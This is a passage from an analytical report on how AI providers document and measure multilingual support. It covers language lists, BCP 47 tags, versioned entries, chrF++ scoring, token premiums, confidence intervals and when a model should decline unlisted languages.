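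By contrast, Anthropic publishes no list of supported languages but gives scores for four models in 15 languages, including English. The test, Global-MMLU, extends MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam, to 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8% in Spanish and 98.5% in Yoruba, its lowest score. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, reaches 98.1% in Spanish and 87.0% in Yoruba.

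The separate columns are useful because the weakness is mostly in the cheaper model. A company that advertised all four models with Fable's figures would mislead anyone who could afford only Haiku. The clinic still has no figure for Hausa, and the Yoruba score is a poor substitute because the two languages, though both spoken in Nigeria, belong to different families.

Scores relative to English can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. On Meta's ten-language test, Google's Gemma 4 31B completed 43.2% of tasks in English and 32.5% in Hindi, keeping 75% of its English performance. Muse Glimmer completed 73.7% in English and 53.6% in Hindi, keeping 73%. In a table like Anthropic's, Gemma would look like the better choice for Hindi, although Muse Glimmer completed far more of the Hindi tasks. Anthropic does not give the English scores on the page, so a reader cannot convert its percentages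 into shares of correct answers.

The test conditions also make the models look slightly better than they would in practice. Anthropic used the maximum effort setting, which lets a model reason longer before answering and so costs more. A clinic with a tight budget would probably choose a lower setting. Anthropic also excluded questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer, although a user would consider these failures. The exclusions were at most 1.7% of the questions for any one score, but Fable 5.2's scores in the 14 other languages are all within 1.3 points of one another, so uneven exclusions could change their order.

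Older copies of the page show how both the data and the claims have changed.

| Copy | Test | Newest models included | Lowest score in Yoruba | Advice on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | MMLU in professional human translation | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 46.1% (Haiku 3.5) | "We encourage testing" |
| June 2026 | The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% (Haiku 4.5) | "Consider testing" |
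| November 2026 | Global-MMLU | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 87.0% (Haiku 5.5) | "Test" |

In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude "maintains consistent relative performance across both widely-spoken and lower-resource languages", which made it "a reliable choice for multilingual applications". The table underneath contradicted this for the smaller models. Relative to its English score, Haiku 3.5 scored 95.3% in French, 64.7% in Swahili and 46.1% in Yoruba. Even Opus 4, the strongest model in the table, scored only 78.9% in Yoruba.

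The same sentence was still there in June 2026, above a table in which Haiku 4.5 scored 52.7% in Yoruba. The table was also out of date by then. Anthropic had marked three of the table's five models as deprecated and included nothing newer than the 4.5 generation, although Mukherjee and colleagues had published their tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in May. A developer using Opus 4.6 had to guess whether the old figures still applied.

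By November, Anthropic had removed the sentence, although the scores supported it better than ever. It had also changed its suggestion to test other languages into an instruction. The revised page is more cautious and more current than either earlier copy.

It is harder to say how much the models improved. Haiku's Yoruba score rose from 52.7% to 87.0% between the June and November copies, but Anthropic changed the test and the reasoning setting as well as the model. It also replaced the old table and did not run the earlier models on the new test, so readers cannot use the published figures to separate these effects. The October table had a similar but smaller problem, because Anthropic had given only some of the models extra time to reason.

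Some of the advice on the current page is useful to buyers whatever language they need. Anthropic says that Claude infers which language to answer in, but that developers of finished products should state the language in the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The clinic could do this in one line. Anthropic also recommends writing in a language's "native script" rather than a transliteration, but this leaves the choice unclear for Hausa, which has two scripts.

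### Is it true that no major provider publishes a list?

Meta's Llama 3 documentation was already a counterexample to the claim Mukherjee and colleagues make in a footnote, and Muse Glimmer's appendix is a more detailed one.

Cohere is another likely exception. In their own survey, Mukherjee and colleagues describe Aya-23, a Cohere model that covers fewer languages in order to perform better in 23 of them, and that was released with detailed results. This contradicts the footnote if Cohere counts as a major provider, as Meta does under any reasonable definition.

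Mukherjee and colleagues have better support for their narrower point, that none of the five models they tested came with a complete list of languages. Anthropic's page confirms this for Claude. It names the languages in the test and adds that Claude is capable in many others, without naming any. Anthropic also writes that Claude works in "most world languages that use standard Unicode characters". This condition excludes almost no written languages, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character on a computer, covers nearly every writing system in use today.

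A complete list should also come with an explanation of what it means when a language is missing. Meta's list for Muse Glimmer doesn't make this clear, because it omits Chinese, Japanese and Korean even though Meta believes the model works in all three. Wolof is missing too, but for a quite different reason.

The published lists also differ too much for a buyer to compare them. Meta says that Alibaba's Qwen3 models cover 119 languages and that its own model, Muse Glimmer, covers 137 varieties. Without a shared rule for what counts, the larger number is not evidence of broader support. In Meta's own tests, Qwen3.6 27B apparently does much better than Muse Glimmer in at least one language, Wolof.

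### How model repositories lose the detail

Even when a developer carefully lists a model's languages, most of that information may not reach users. Developers usually publish open-weight models through a repository, a website that hosts the files with a short description. Meta released Muse Glimmer through the best-known repository, Hugging Face. Entries can carry language tags, which visitors use to narrow a search. A developer whose model covers more than 50 languages may enter only the tag "multilingual". A search for Hausa models would then miss it, even if the full documentation names Hausa, and a count of Hausa models based on the tags would be too low.

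Tags for individual languages are better but can still merge entries that a provider lists separately. Meta places Standard Arabic in its strong tier and five spoken varieties, including Egyptian and Mesopotamian Arabic, in its usable tier. The two-letter code for Arabic, "ar", covers all six, so a developer in Cairo who relied on the tag could not tell that Meta rates the model lower for Egyptian Arabic than for Standard Arabic.

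The more precise three-letter codes would keep Egyptian and Standard Arabic apart, but they would still merge Brazilian with European Portuguese and the two scripts for Hindi. Meta avoids this by adding codes for script and region. A repository could store those too, but many users would still search by a language's plain name, so the repository would also have to link each name to all its codes.

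A language tag also doesn't include the evidence behind it. If Muse Glimmer's entry had the tag "ha", the clinic could find the model by searching for Hausa. But it would have to read to the last table of the technical report's multilingual appendix to learn that the claim covers only the Latin script, that Meta rates the model as usable rather than strong, and that the rating comes from translation tests.

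## What should a versioned language list contain?

A provider could publish a list with one entry per language, giving the details that a repository tag leaves out. Each entry would name the language precisely, rate the model separately for each use, cite the evidence, identify the exact model version and record any changes.

### Naming the language

Most language codes come from ISO 639, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The best-known codes have two letters, such as "ha" for Hausa, but fewer than 200 languages have one. ISO 639-3 gives nearly every known language a three-letter code, such as "hau" for Hausa. In 2023, ISO replaced the separate parts of ISO 639 with a single standard, *Code for individual languages and language groups*, but people still call the three-letter codes ISO 639-3.

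BCP 47, the internet's standard for language tags, joins short codes with hyphens in the order language, script, region and variant. *RFC 5646 Language Tags* (Phillips and Davis, 2009) gives the example "sr-Latn-RS" for Serbian in Latin script as used in Serbia. The clinic would look for "ha-Latn" if its patients write Boko and "ha-Arab" if they write Ajami. BCP 47 is the natural choice for a language list because web software already relies on it. *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, W3C, tells people who write web specifications to refer to BCP 47 when their specifications identify languages.

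Arabic is a hard case because ISO codes it both as one language and as many. According to Ethnologue's *Arabic* page, "ara" is a macrolanguage code, used when people treat Arabic as a single language. Egyptian, Algerian, Gulf and more than 20 other varieties also have their own codes, used when people treat them as separate languages.

In a versioned language list, a provider should use "arb" for Standard Arabic and "arz" for Egyptian, and link both to "ar" so that a search for the familiar code still finds them. W3C's *Which language tag is right for me?* also recommends the more specific code in most cases, but makes an exception for the dominant member of a group, so Standard Arabic may be better tagged "ar" than "arb". That exception makes sense for web pages, because older software expects "ar", but in a list of supported languages "ar" would be as ambiguous as it is in a repository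 tag.

Treating a broad language code as a narrow one can also make the evidence unreliable. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (2023) reports that relabelling text from the Malay macrolanguage as Standard Malay caused a large drop in a language identifier's performance, because the macrolanguage code covers a very diverse set of languages.

Serbian is written in both Cyrillic ("sr-Cyrl") and Latin letters ("sr-Latn"), and a model trained on much more of one may do worse in the other. A provider that has tested its model only on Cyrillic text should list only "sr-Cyrl".

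Software can easily lose this distinction. To compare tools that shared no coding scheme, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cut every code at its first hyphen or underscore, which turned "zh_Hant" (Chinese in traditional characters) into "zh". They did this because reconciling so many schemes by hand was infeasible, but the same step would merge the two Serbian entries. Each entry should therefore also have a plain name, such as "Serbian (Latin script)". Alternative names would help too. For example, W3C points out that Filipino and Tagalog have different codes, although many people regard them as one language.

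Hindi in Latin script ("hi-Latn") is harder still, because its spelling varies. MultiLingual's *Localizing user experience* describes Hindi speakers who type in both Devanagari and Latin letters and use several accepted spellings. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains language data for phones and computers, has a separate entry for romanised Hindi, and Unicode Consortium's *Hindi [Latin] Delta* lists "Hinglish" as its alternative name. But Hinglish usually means Hindi mixed with English, and a model could handle pure Hindi in Latin letters and still do poorly on the mixture.

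A provider might also test romanised Hindi using text that a program had converted from Devanagari into Latin letters. The converted text would probably spell each word only one way, so the results could overstate how well the model handles real messages. BCP 47 has an extension for labelling converted text. W3C's example is Ukrainian converted from Cyrillic into Latin letters, and the Hindi equivalent would be "hi-Latn-t-hi-deva". Few buyers could read such a tag, so it should come with a plain-language note.

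Wrong codes are common enough that providers should check theirs before publishing. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of multilingual text collections, found that one collection, OSCAR, labeled Alemannic German as "als", the code for Tosk Albanian. *GlotLID* (2023) describes the same misuse of "als" in a language identifier that developers had used to filter web text, so the error may have spread from the tool to the data. In another collection, JW300, 48 of the 417 codes belonged to sign languages, although the collection consists of written text. A provider that counted those codes would overstate its coverage by more than a tenth.

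Software can do part of the checking. *GlotEval* (2025) describes a tool that recognises "zh", "zho" and "Chinese" as labels for the same language, detects the script from up to 100 lines of text, and reports whether each match was exact and whether the code is a macrolanguage. A person would still need to resolve the doubtful matches.

### Reading, writing, listening and speaking

An entry should rate text input, text output, speech input and speech output separately. The Mirandese example showed why reading and writing can differ. Some of the clinic's patients may prefer to send voice messages, and a good rating for written Hausa is no evidence that the model understands spoken Hausa.

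Speech services already treat input and output differently. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide for developers listed 57 languages that the company's software could transcribe or translate, but the software translated only into English. It could turn a Swahili recording into English but not an English recording into Swahili, so "supports Swahili" would have been true of translation in only one direction.

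The script code also needs different treatment for speech. W3C notes that it is irrelevant to an audio track, but a transcript still has a script. OpenAI warned that its models might not choose the writing style a user wants, such as simplified or traditional Chinese. An entry for transcribing Serbian should therefore specify the transcript's script. The spoken variety often matters more for recordings than for text. For example, many Arabic speakers write Standard Arabic but speak Egyptian or another variety at home.

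Translation quality also depends on the pair of languages and the direction. A model that covers 200 languages has 39,800 possible directions (200 × 199). MultiLingual's *Fewer Than You Think* criticizes companies for advertising the number of languages and leaving out the pairs. Its examples are two translation models, Meta's No Language Left Behind, with over 200 languages, and Google's TranslateGemma, with 55 language pairs. The article says neither comes with a full table of pairs, but it discusses only the model cards, and scores for individual pairs may be elsewhere in the documentation.

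Suppose a nurse who speaks Hausa needs to understand a patient who speaks Fulfulde, another major language of northern Nigeria. Good scores between English and each language would not establish that the model translates well from Fulfulde to Hausa. Many systems translate such pairs through English, so errors can arise in either step. No provider could have speakers check all 39,800 directions among 200 languages, but it could name the pairs it had tested and disclose whether it routes the others through English.

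### Support tiers and their evidence

A tier is a short label, such as "strong" or "limited", that lets a buyer scan the list before reading the detailed cards. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, last updated in October 2024, in effect uses three tiers. Cohere reports strong performance in ten languages important to global business, including English and Arabic. It describes another 13 as "lower-resource and less rigorously evaluated". It warns that the model will sometimes answer in other languages, but that the results are "unlikely to be reliable".

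Few providers are as candid about where their testing is thin. But the middle tier combines how well the model performs with how thoroughly Cohere has tested it. A language with a mediocre score on a thorough test could be in the same tier as one with an excellent score on a quick check, and a buyer should treat them differently. Elsewhere on the card, Cohere says it designed the models to generate text "well" in the same 13 languages, but it doesn't name them, and the claim is hard to assess without results. A better list would have one column for the rating and another for the strength of the evidence.

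A language list is easier to check if it states its cut-off. OpenAI listed only languages in which its speech model, Whisper, had a word error rate below 50%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. The list left out 41 of the 98 languages the model was trained on, and OpenAI warned that results in those would be poor.

The cut-off was lenient, since a model could make almost one error for every two words and still qualify. A transcript with that many errors might be enough to find out what a recording is about, but it would be dangerous for instructions on taking tablets. Whether a model qualifies also depends on how the text is prepared for scoring. Deepgram, which has an interest in the matter because it sells a competing service, argues that OpenAI's method of cleaning up text before scoring made Whisper look more accurate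 than it was in Tamil, Hindi and Bengali. Any rule based on a score should be published with the scoring method.

OpenAI has since dropped both the named list and the cut-off. In the current guide, OpenAI writes that Whisper "supports 98 languages, but accuracy varies by language". The apparent increase from 57 languages to 98 came from a looser definition of support, and OpenAI gives no sign that Whisper itself improved. For OpenAI's newer model, gpt-transcribe, the guide gives examples of accepted language codes but no full list.

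Cohere's documentation has also become less specific about languages. On its page for Command A+, released on 20 May 2026, Cohere claims support for 48 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. The page does not name the other 24 or sort the languages into tiers. In its announcement, Cohere (2026) reports gains in translation and multilingual reasoning, but the mathematics test it translated to measure multilingual reasoning covers only Arabic, Japanese and Korean.

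A list of named languages can also mislead if it isn't clearly tied to a model. Cohere's *Supported Languages* lists 109 languages, including Hausa, for an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that software can search by meaning and does not write replies. A clinic manager who saw the list might reasonably conclude that Cohere's chat models support Hausa. The list has no script codes, tiers, dates or model version.

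Providers should also list the languages they tested and rejected, marked "tested and below the threshold", and keep these separate from any untested languages.

### Why each entry needs a version

Providers often change a model without changing the name they sell it under. A snapshot is a fixed copy with its own identifier, such as Cohere's "command-a-plus-05-2026". Readers can be confident that a rating applies only if they use the snapshot that the provider tested.

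An update can make a model worse in one language while improving it overall. For example, developers may retrain a model to write better code using data that contains very little Hausa. Smaller models in the same family can differ even more, as Anthropic's cheaper model did in its Yoruba scores. Some models also lack an ability that others in their family have. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the "turbo" version of Whisper returns text in the original language even when a user asks for an English translation.

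The product can also change when the model does not. A provider might add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens messages, trained mostly on English. If the classifier mistook ordinary Hausa questions about tablets for requests about overdoses, the product would refuse to answer patients even though the main model could have. The list therefore needs to record the classifier's version as well as the model's.

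There is little evidence on how often a new model version performs worse in a language than the previous one, partly because providers rarely publish results for successive versions on the same test in the same language. The lack of evidence is a reason to start keeping records, but also not to assume that such regressions are common.

Old lists must stay available after a new version appears. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* announced the launch of a speech model that supports 43 languages. The web page for version 1.5 has since become *MAI Transcribe 2*, which reports results for version 2.1 across 60 languages. A customer still using version 1.5 could easily assume that it supports the newer model's languages. Anthropic replaced its language table in a similar way. A permanent page for each version would prevent this confusion.

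The list should also record changes language by language. Cohere writes in its release notes for Command A+ that supporting 48 languages "more than doubles" the support in its earlier models, which covered 23. The net gain is 25, but a reader can't tell from the totals whether Cohere added 25 languages or added 27 and dropped two.

### An invented entry through two releases

The following entry, the model Baobab and all the figures are invented. The provider rates a use as "recommended" if at least 95% of answers pass its test and "limited" if 80% to 94% do. For text output, an answer passes if it reaches the user, is in Hausa and is correct.

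| Field | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Hausa, Latin script (ha-Latn) | The same |
| Model snapshot | Baobab 2.0, 2 March | Baobab 2.1, 14 September |
| Safety classifier | Version 5 | Version 6 |
| Text input | Recommended (97%) | Recommended (97%) |
| Text output | Recommended (96%) | Limited (89%) |
| Speech input | Not tested | Limited (82%) |
| Speech output | Not offered | Not offered |
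| Evidence for text output | 500 patients' questions, graded by Hausa-speaking clinicians | The same questions and graders |

The entry for the second release would come with a changelog line:

> 14 September: Text output for Hausa in Latin script (ha-Latn) changed from "recommended" to "limited". Passes fell from 480 to 445 out of 500, and the new safety classifier accounts for 25 of the 35 additional failures. Baobab 2.0 remains available until 14 March.

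If the provider tested 40 languages and the other 39 each gained one point, its average score would rise by 0.8 points despite the seven-point fall in Hausa. A fall that large is also unlikely to be due to chance on a test of 500 questions.

The changelog line gives the clinic a reason to stay on Baobab 2.0 for now, but the clinic also needs to know which classifier it would get. If the provider applied version 6 to both models, Baobab 2.0 would lose roughly the same 25 answers and fall to about 91%, below the clinic's threshold. The clinic would then do better to ask the provider to fix the classifier. The end date matters because providers withdraw old models. OpenAI, for instance, will shut down Whisper and several other speech models on its service on 26 February 2027.

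### What should a model do outside its list?

A provider that publishes a language list also has to decide how the model should respond when someone writes in a language that isn't on it. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the model should decline and offer an alternative, because fluent-looking text hides failures from users, while an open refusal shows them where the model's ability ends. Current models mostly answer anyway. In the study's story and conversation tasks, only the open-weight models regularly declined.

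How strong the argument is depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a correct answer is worth one point to the user, a wrong answer that the user believes costs *h* points, and a refusal is worth nothing. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering is better on average when

*p* > *h* ÷ (1 + *h*)

For a tourist choosing a restaurant, a bad answer might do about as much harm as a good one does good, so the model should answer if it is right more than half the time. If a wrong dose is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, the model needs to be right more than 95% of the time. A useful alternative to answering raises the threshold. If the model refuses but gives a nurse's telephone number, and that is half as good as a right dose, the threshold for giving a dose becomes 97.5%.

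The same reasoning is also the best argument against a general rule of refusal. Many people who speak an unlisted language have no nurse to call and read no better-supported language, so a refusal leaves them with nothing. A farmer who wants the gist of a letter may be well served by a model that is right 70% of the time, especially if a neighbour can check the important parts. Refusal would also mainly affect speakers of low-resource languages, who already have the fewest tools. And if nobody can use a model in a language, the provider gets fewer complaints and corrections that might help improve the model in that language.

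Published lists are also too unreliable to determine which languages a model should refuse. Llama 3.1 8B scored far better on moral dilemmas in Arabic, which its documentation doesn't list, than in Spanish, which it does. If Muse Glimmer refused every language missing from Meta's list, it would turn away people writing in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which are missing mainly because of how one translation score treats them. A provider has much better grounds for refusing a language when it has tested the model in that language and found it inadequate than when it hasn't tested it.

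Warnings are a milder option. Cohere's warning about unlisted languages is in a model card, which a developer might read but a patient never will. OpenAI's gpt-transcribe returns an empty list of languages when it can't reliably identify the language being spoken. Software can detect the empty list and pass the recording to a person, so this warning can protect patients who never see it. OpenAI also rejects language codes that the service doesn't support, so developers learn about the problem before any patient is involved.

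A warning inside a chat has to be in a language the user reads, but a model that writes that language badly may write the warning badly too. The provider could have a speaker of that language write one fixed message in advance, which costs far less than making the model reliable. Even a clear warning has limited value if the user can't judge the answer or find another source, and people may stop noticing a warning that appears in every conversation.

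Refusing particular tasks is usually better than refusing a whole language. Mukherjee and colleagues raise the possibility of doing this for Mirandese, which a model might read well but write badly. They do not settle how to weigh the harm against the benefit. Their paper reads "We do have a concrete answer" but gives none, so the sentence is probably missing a "not".

The clinic could apply the same approach to the invented Baobab 2.1. With text output at 89%, the model could still give opening hours in Hausa and summarise patients' messages for staff in English, but it would pass questions about doses to a nurse. The provider could set these defaults, publish them next to the tier, and let customers choose stricter ones, since only the clinic knows whether a nurse is on duty.

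Any such policy depends on identifying the language correctly, and language identifiers often confuse closely related languages. A strict rule could refuse someone writing in a supported language because the software mistook that language for a related one. A short message that mixes Hausa and English is also easy to misidentify. Asking the person which language they want would resolve many of these cases, and Mukherjee and colleagues include this among their alternatives to a bare refusal.

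The choice of a fallback language needs similar care. Web browsers can send a site an ordered list of a user's preferred languages, so a model could offer the next language on that list instead of assuming English. W3C describes "locale fallback", in which software tries a more general language tag when it finds no match for a specific one. For a patient who reads only Ajami, that process could replace "ha-Arab" with "ha" and produce a reply in Latin letters that the patient can't read.

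## How should quality in each language be measured and reported?

A rating such as "recommended" in a language list is only as good as the test results behind it. On a language-level evaluation card, six measures would cover most of what a buyer needs to know about quality:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Language fidelity | Answers in the requested language ÷ all answers |
| Task accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all questions |
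| Translation quality | chrF++ score, from 0 to 100, for each direction |
| Instruction following | Answers that meet every requirement ÷ all answers |
| Fluency | Sum of native speakers' ratings ÷ number of ratings |
| Token premium | Tokens for a text in the language ÷ tokens for the same text in English |

### Language fidelity, accuracy and instructions

Researchers differ on how much of an answer must be in the requested language. *LinguaMap* (2026) passes an answer if its main language is correct, so a Hausa answer with one English sentence can still pass. *TLPO* (2026) fails an answer if any word contains a character outside the requested language's character set. That rule catches an English word in a Hindi answer but misses most English words in a Hausa one, because Boko, the Latin alphabet for Hausa, uses nearly the same letters as English.

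The checker also needs exceptions. *BabelArena* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks with software tools, exempts names that its designers deliberately left untranslated. The clinic would want a similar exception for medicine brand names. A card should name the checker, its exceptions and the unit counted, which could be tokens, lines or whole responses. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports a separate error rate for each.

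Like the clinic's threshold, the card should count answers that are correct and in the right language, and it should break down the failures by type. Suppose a model answers 100 Hausa questions. It gets 80 right in Hausa, 12 right in English, five wrong in Hausa and three wrong in English. The clinic might get some of the 12 English answers in Hausa instead by stating the language in its standing instructions, but that would not correct the five wrong answers in Hausa.

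Accuracy depends on the rule for marking an answer correct. If the expected answer is "Ankara" and a model replies in Turkish with "Ankara'da" ("in Ankara"), a program that requires an exact match will mark it wrong. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that exact match and several other common rules come largely from work on English. These rules can be poor guides to quality in languages with many word endings or no standard spelling. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but they test only whether a model can recognise the right answer, which it can sometimes guess.

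The clinic might also tell a model to answer in at most three sentences and end with a telephone number. IFEval, a common test of instruction following, uses requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Checks designed for English may not work in other languages, since Thai puts no spaces between words and Arabic has no capital letters. These checks also don't measure whether the advice is good.

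Tests of instruction following are rare in the languages with the least digital text. In the benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited, instruction following made up 1% of the entries for these languages, compared with 29% for translation and 25% for sentiment and other classification tasks.

### How chrF++ scores a translation

Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, proposed the score that Meta later used for its language tiers. It compares a machine translation with a human one, called the reference. Suppose the reference for a Hausa sentence is "take two tablets". One model translates the sentence as "take two pills" and another as "take ten tablets". A program scores each translation in five steps:

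1. Ignore the spaces and list every run of one to six characters in both texts.
2. List every single word and every pair of neighbouring words. This step is the "++", which the older chrF score lacks.
3. Count the matches for each of these eight lengths. Precision is the share of the machine translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the machine translation.
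4. Average the eight precisions to get *P* and the eight recalls to get *R*.
5. Calculate 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*) and multiply by 100. This formula gives recall twice the weight of precision, so leaving something out usually costs more than adding something.

| Length of run | Runs in the reference | Matches in "take two pills" | Matches in "take ten tablets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 14 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 14 |
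| 2 characters | 13 | 6 of 11 | 10 of 13 |
| 3 characters | 12 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 12 |
| 4 characters | 11 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 11 |
| 5 characters | 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| 6 characters | 9 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 9 |
| 1 word | 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 words | 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

For "take two pills", *P* is 50.8%, *R* is 44.7% and the score is 45.8. For "take ten tablets", *P* and *R* are both 51.6%, so the score is 51.6. The translation with the dangerous dose scores higher than the correct one. It would also exceed Meta's cut-off of 50 for "strong", although Meta applies that cut-off to whole test sets rather than single sentences.

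The example shows the score's main weakness, which is that it does not account for meaning. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out that measures of this kind often ignore similarities in meaning, such as that between "canine" and "dog". The score also penalizes a wrong number no more than any other error of a few characters.

chrF++ is more useful over many sentences. Popović compared it with human ratings of translations into English and Russian and found an average correlation of 0.585, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The older chrF reached 0.574. Neither result shows how well chrF++ works for Hausa. For Chinese, Popović entered only chrF in a 2017 competition, because what counts as a Chinese word is generally unclear. Meta's use of chrF++ for Chinese nine years later was questionable.

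Comparisons between target languages are also risky. In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 45.46 when translating into English and 35.44 when translating out of it. The model may well be worse at writing other languages than at reading them, but word length and grammar also affect the score, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. It is safer to compare two models translating the same text into the same language. The card should also state how the provider calculated the overall score, because *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) shows that a program can either pool counts across the whole test set or average the sentences' scores.

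### Fluency

Native speakers are the best judges of whether a model's Hausa sounds natural, but they need a written guide to score consistently with one another. *BabelArena* has a five-point guide for translations, in which 1 means a reader cannot reliably recover the intended meaning. Human experts and an LLM judge both use it, so the judge's scores can be checked against the experts'.

An average rating can hide the worst answers. Four answers rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 average 4, as do four answers all rated 4, but a clinic using the model would care most about the 1. A model card should therefore give the share of answers with the lowest ratings. It should also give the number of raters, the language variety they speak and how often they agreed. Raters in one language may be stricter than raters in another, so fluency ratings are better for comparing two versions of a model in Hausa than for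 comparing a model's Hausa with its French.

LLM judges are cheaper than human speakers, but Peppin and colleagues expect them to be less reliable in low-resource languages. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* gives mixed evidence from Upper Sorbian. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek and Kimi, found language or transformation errors in 37.6% and 36.2% of the texts, compared with 0.1% in English for both. They disagreed far more about invented content, which Kimi reported at most a third as often as DeepSeek. A provider that uses an LLM judge should name it and report its results separately from speakers' ratings.

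### What the same text costs

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured the token premium by counting the tokens in professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. The French translations took between 1.31 and 1.58 times as many tokens as the English, depending on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The Hindi translations took 1.34 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 and 4.56 times as many with Alibaba's Qwen3. Because a language's premium varies by model, each model card needs its own figure.

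The script explains only part of the difference. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba had the highest premium of the tested languages with GPT-4o, even though it uses the Latin alphabet. But script can matter a great deal within one language. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the premium for Tamasheq, a Saharan language, falls drastically when the text is in Latin letters instead of Tifinagh. Hausa would therefore need separate figures for its Latin (Boko) and Arabic (Ajami) scripts.

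A high premium also limits how much text a model can handle at once. Serval calculates that a 128,000-token limit holds only as much French text as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens would hold in English. Long conversations can also widen the price gap, because Google doubles the per-token price of Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. In a simulation that resent the whole conversation each turn, French reached the higher price at turn 29 and English at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. The simulation left out caching, which lets customers pay less for text they have already sent, so the real gap could be smaller.

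The premium does not show how many tokens a model uses for English. The tokenizer shared by Anthropic's newest models used about 84,000 tokens for the English news text, while the other tokenizers used 52,000 to 54,000. The Anthropic tokenizer's French premium of 1.45 is lower than the 1.58 for Meta's Llama 3, but it used about 122,000 tokens for the French text, while Llama 3 used no more than about 85,000. The card should give both the premium and the number of tokens for a fixed text, so that a buyer can multiply the count by each provider's price.

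Providers also need to agree on how to average token ratios across sentences. Suppose one sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 30 in Hausa, and another takes 100 and 150. The ratio of the totals is 180 ÷ 110, or about 1.6, while the average of the two sentences' ratios is 2.25. Serval uses totals, which are better for estimating a bill, while *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* averages the ratios.

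### Why an average can hide a failure

The model in the earlier example, Model A, scores 90% in nine languages and 40% in Hausa. Suppose Model B scores 80% in all ten. Suppose also that each of the other nine languages has 200 million speakers, while Hausa has 94 million.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85% | 80% |
| Average weighted by speakers | 87.5% | 80% |
| Minimum | 40% | 80% |

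Model A scores higher on both averages, but it would be the wrong choice for the clinic. Weighting by speakers makes it look even better, because Hausa has fewer speakers than the other languages. A government might still want the weighted average to estimate how many people a model could serve well, although the weights are based on speakers rather than actual users.

The minimum shows the weak score, but it also depends on which languages the provider tests. If a provider tests an eleventh language and the model scores 30%, the minimum falls even though the model is no worse, so a provider judged by its minimum would have a reason to test fewer languages. The minimum can also stay at 40% when Model A gets worse in every language except Hausa. None of the three figures can replace a table with a score for each language.

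In Anthropic's current table, Claude Haiku 5.5 averages 96.3% across the 14 languages other than English, which equals the lowest score of the stronger Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why "percentage of English" misleads

Suppose a model scores 90% in English and 45% in Hausa on questions with four options. The Hausa score is half the English one, so the model seems to keep half its ability. But a model that knew nothing would get about 25% by guessing. Subtracting this from both scores gives a better comparison:

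(45 − 25) ÷ (90 − 25) = 20 ÷ 65 ≈ 31%

The distortion is greatest for weak models. Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, has a relative score of 46.1% in Yoruba. If it scored 70% in English (an invented figure), it answered about 32% of the Yoruba questions correctly, only seven points better than guessing. Corrected for guessing, its relative score would be about 16%.

When the English score is high, reporting other languages as a percentage of it can make a large increase in errors look small. If Haiku 5.5 scores 90% in English, again an invented figure, its relative score of 87.0% in Yoruba means that it gets about 78% of the questions right, so it makes more than twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English.

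The correction assumes that the model picks at random when it cannot determine the answer, but a model may favour one option or decline to answer. Providers should publish the actual scores in both languages and the number of answer options, so that readers can make their own comparisons.

### How certain is a score?

A test covers only a sample of the questions people might ask, so each score needs a confidence interval. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* independent questions, an approximate 95% interval is:

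*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

In the invented entry for Baobab 2.0, 480 of 500 Hausa answers passed, which is 96%. The confidence interval runs from about 94% to 98%, so the true rate could be slightly below the 95% needed for "recommended". A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be above 95%.

This formula fails for small tests with very high or low scores. If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives 100% with a margin of error of zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 84% to 100%.

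Questions that resemble one another also make a score look more certain than it is. A draft by Serval treated news sentences as separate samples. The published version treats whole articles as samples, which made the intervals about 1.6 times wider. If the clinic tested a model on 500 messages from 50 patients, it should likewise treat the patients as samples.

An interval covers only chance variation in the sample. In one test from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, an Upper Sorbian faithfulness score of 4.93 out of 5 had an interval of 4.91 to 4.94. Kimi was the only judge, and the interval would be just as narrow if Kimi had missed the same errors every time. Models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. *Position* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards" that would report this variation, the prompts and the scoring method.

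### How should a card show missing results?

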